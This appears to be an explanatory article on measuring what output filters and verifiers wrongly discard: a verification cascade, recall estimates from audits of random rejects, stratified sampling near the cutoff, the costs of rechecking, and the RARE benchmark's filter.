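The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and gained 0.83 points of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.36 points to a gain of 4.86. For comparison, Do Rosario and Atef also escalated claims at random. Choosing claims by confidence was more accurate at all six budgets they tried, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. They work for a company that sells claim verification and is a paying customer of both models' developers. They have released their predictions and code.

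The last row of the table shows how much better the cascade could have been if it had escalated the right claims. Jev's confidence was only a moderate guide to its mistakes. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher confidence about 72% of the time.

The mismatch was worst among claims that Jev rated about 5% likely to be supported, of which 29% were supported. If supported claims are the good candidates, Jev rejected these with about 95% confidence, so a rule that escalates only doubtful verdicts never sends them to the judge. Catching them would require escalating every verdict below a confidence threshold set above 95%, and the strictest threshold in the study already escalated 64.8% of all claims.

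The judge, GPT-6 Astra, might also have rejected the supported claims that Jev discarded. The published rates imply that Jev accepted 243 of the 297 supported claims and GPT-6 Astra only 218, so a supported claim was on average more likely to be accepted if only Jev saw it. GPT-6 Astra also made 66 of Jev's 100 mistakes. The cascade's main benefit was approving fewer unsupported claims than Jev alone, and even that improvement was only marginally statistically significant.

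Escalation, like repeating a test, helps candidates that fall near the cutoff by chance, as one sample of resveratrol did. It helps much less with those that a proxy systematically underrates, such as Prontosil or a correct answer that hedges, because they can score far below the cutoff.

### Judging a sample of the rejects

A random sample of rejects can reveal confident mistakes, because the filter's scores don't affect which rejects the judge sees. Calculating recall from the results still requires care. In medicine, researchers often give a definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. If they calculate the first test's recall from only the patients who had both tests, the estimate is too high, which statisticians call partial verification bias.

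Suppose a filter passes 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the judge finds that 100 of the 1,000 are good. The judge also checks 300 of the 9,000 rejects, chosen at random, and finds three good ones. Among all the outputs that the judge has seen, the filter passed 100 of 103 good ones, which looks like a recall of 97%. But each of the 300 rejects stands for 30, so the three good ones stand for about 90, and the corrected estimate of recall is 100 out of 190, or 53%. The correction is to count each judged output as many times as the number of outputs it represents:

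recall = *G* / (*G* + *R* × *h* / *m*),

where *G* is the number of good outputs that passed, *R* is the number of rejects, and *h* is the number of good ones found in a random sample of *m* rejects. With only three finds, the estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 84%.

If the judge finds no good outputs among the 300, estimated recall is 100%, but this is not strong evidence that the filter loses little. If a share *p* of the rejects is good, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 1%. (After *m* checks with no finds, the upper limit on *p* is approximately 3/*m*.) So about 90 good outputs may remain among the 9,000 rejects, and recall could again be as low as 53%.

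Larger audits narrow the range slowly. If the judge checked 900 rejects and found no good ones, recall would be at least 78%. Showing that it is at least 90% would take about 2,000 checks that found none, which is twice as many outputs as the filter passed. Smaller pools of rejects need fewer checks. Checking 100 of the 488 Erdős attempts that Aletheia's verifier turned down, and finding no sound ones, would have shown that the verifier's recall was about 50% or more.

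The judge's mistakes can outnumber the good outputs an audit finds, because good outputs are so rare among the rejects. A judge that wrongly approves 1% of bad outputs would approve about three of 300 rejects even if the filter had discarded no good outputs. The team would then estimate that 90 good outputs were missing. The judge approves so few rejects that carefully checking each one again takes little work, and this removes most of the error.

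### Looking harder near the cut

Outputs just below the cutoff are usually more likely to be good than those far below it, so an audit can estimate the number of discarded good outputs more precisely by sampling more heavily near the cutoff. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 rejects lie just below the cutoff and include 50 good outputs, while the other 8,000 include only eight. Checking 300 rejects chosen uniformly at random would estimate the total of 58 good outputs with a standard error of about 41. Checking 150 from each group, and weighting the results by group size, lowers the standard error to about 26. A uniform sample would need about 700 checks to be as precise.

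The drawback is that the audit samples the distant group more thinly, so each reject it checks there represents 53 rejects. The audit could easily miss eight good outputs in that group, but this would do little harm. If the filter confidently rejects a whole kind of good output, however, and 80 of them lie far below the cut, the 150 checks in the distant group would miss all 80 about 22% of the time. An audit confined to the near group would always miss them.

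Kang and colleagues' rule of spreading 10% of the sample evenly gives only weak protection in a small audit. It would spread 30 of the 300 checks over all the rejects. If the other 270 checks were near the cut, the audit would find none of the 80 good outputs about three-quarters of the time.

If a team suspects that its filter underrates certain kinds of output, it can sample those kinds separately. The experiments on reward models suggest starting with kinds such as hedged answers, answers that contradict the user and answers in African American English. Each group sampled this way needs its own weight in the recall estimate, as do the groups near the cut and far from it.

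### When to spend on recall

Judging another group of rejects is worthwhile if

*f* × *a* × *v* > *c*,

where *f* is the share of good outputs in that group, *a* is the judge's recall, *v* is the value of one more good output, and *c* is the cost of judging one reject.

In the example with two groups, suppose the judge makes no mistakes and costs $100 per output. Recovering a good output from the group near the cut costs $2,000, because one in 20 is good. In the distant group it costs $100,000. The average over all rejects is about $15,500, so a team that relied on its overall false omission rate might wrongly conclude that lowering the cut was a waste of money. Rechecking every reject, as TinyV does, is worth the money only when many rejects are good or each recheck costs very little.

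The value *v* is what one more good output is worth, given those the team already has. It falls as the team collects interchangeable outputs, but stays high if the rejects contain a kind of answer that the filter never passes.

Generating new outputs may also be cheaper than searching the rejects. If another 10,000 outputs cost $1 each to write and score, and judging the 1,000 that pass costs $100,000, the team gets about 100 more good outputs for $110,000. That is $1,100 each, compared with $2,000 for recovering one from the rejects near the cut. If writing and scoring an output costs more than $10, recovering rejects is cheaper. But the new outputs go through the same filter, so this comparison assumes that the team doesn't mind losing the same kinds of answer again.

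An audit of 300 rejects costs $30,000 at these prices, nearly a third of what the team spent judging the outputs that passed. It is worth paying for only if the result could lead the team to move the cutoff or change the filter. The result can also apply to many later runs, as long as the filter and the kind of output stay the same.

### Discarding valid items on purpose

Some teams accept losing many good items because a bad item that gets through would do more harm than a good item they throw away. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark for systems that search company documents to answer questions. A language model extracted facts from financial reports, laws and patents, combined them into questions, and filtered both the facts and the questions. To be kept, a question had to pass all five checks, such as having a clear and unique answer.

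Eight researchers checked 480 of the filter's decisions, 240 about facts and 240 about questions. In each group, the filter had passed 120 items and rejected 120.

| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected items that were valid | 51 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Passed items that were flawed | 8 of 120 | 12 of 120 |

So between 40% and 50% of the rejects were valid. Cho and Lee report the same results as a recall of 89.6% for facts and 83.6% for questions, with 4.2% false negatives. They count a flawed item as the positive class, so recall is the share of flawed items that the filter caught, false negatives are flawed items that it passed, and false positives are valid items that it rejected. The 4.2% is a share of all 480 decisions. Among the 240 items that passed, 8.3% were flawed.

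The filter passed 112 of the 163 valid facts in the sample, or 69%. The researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of passed and rejected items, so this figure is not the filter's recall in ordinary use, which depends on the share of facts it passes. At the same error rates, the filter would keep only 35% of valid facts if it normally passes 20% of all facts, and 90% if it normally passes 80%.

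Cho and Lee argue that it is better to exclude some valid content than to keep flawed questions that would make the benchmark's results unreliable. By the rule above, this is reasonable because a language model can easily write another question and no particular question is essential. The argument is weaker if the filter tends to discard one kind of valid question. For example, if it mostly rejects hard questions, writing more will not replace them, and the benchmark will make the systems it tests look better than they are.
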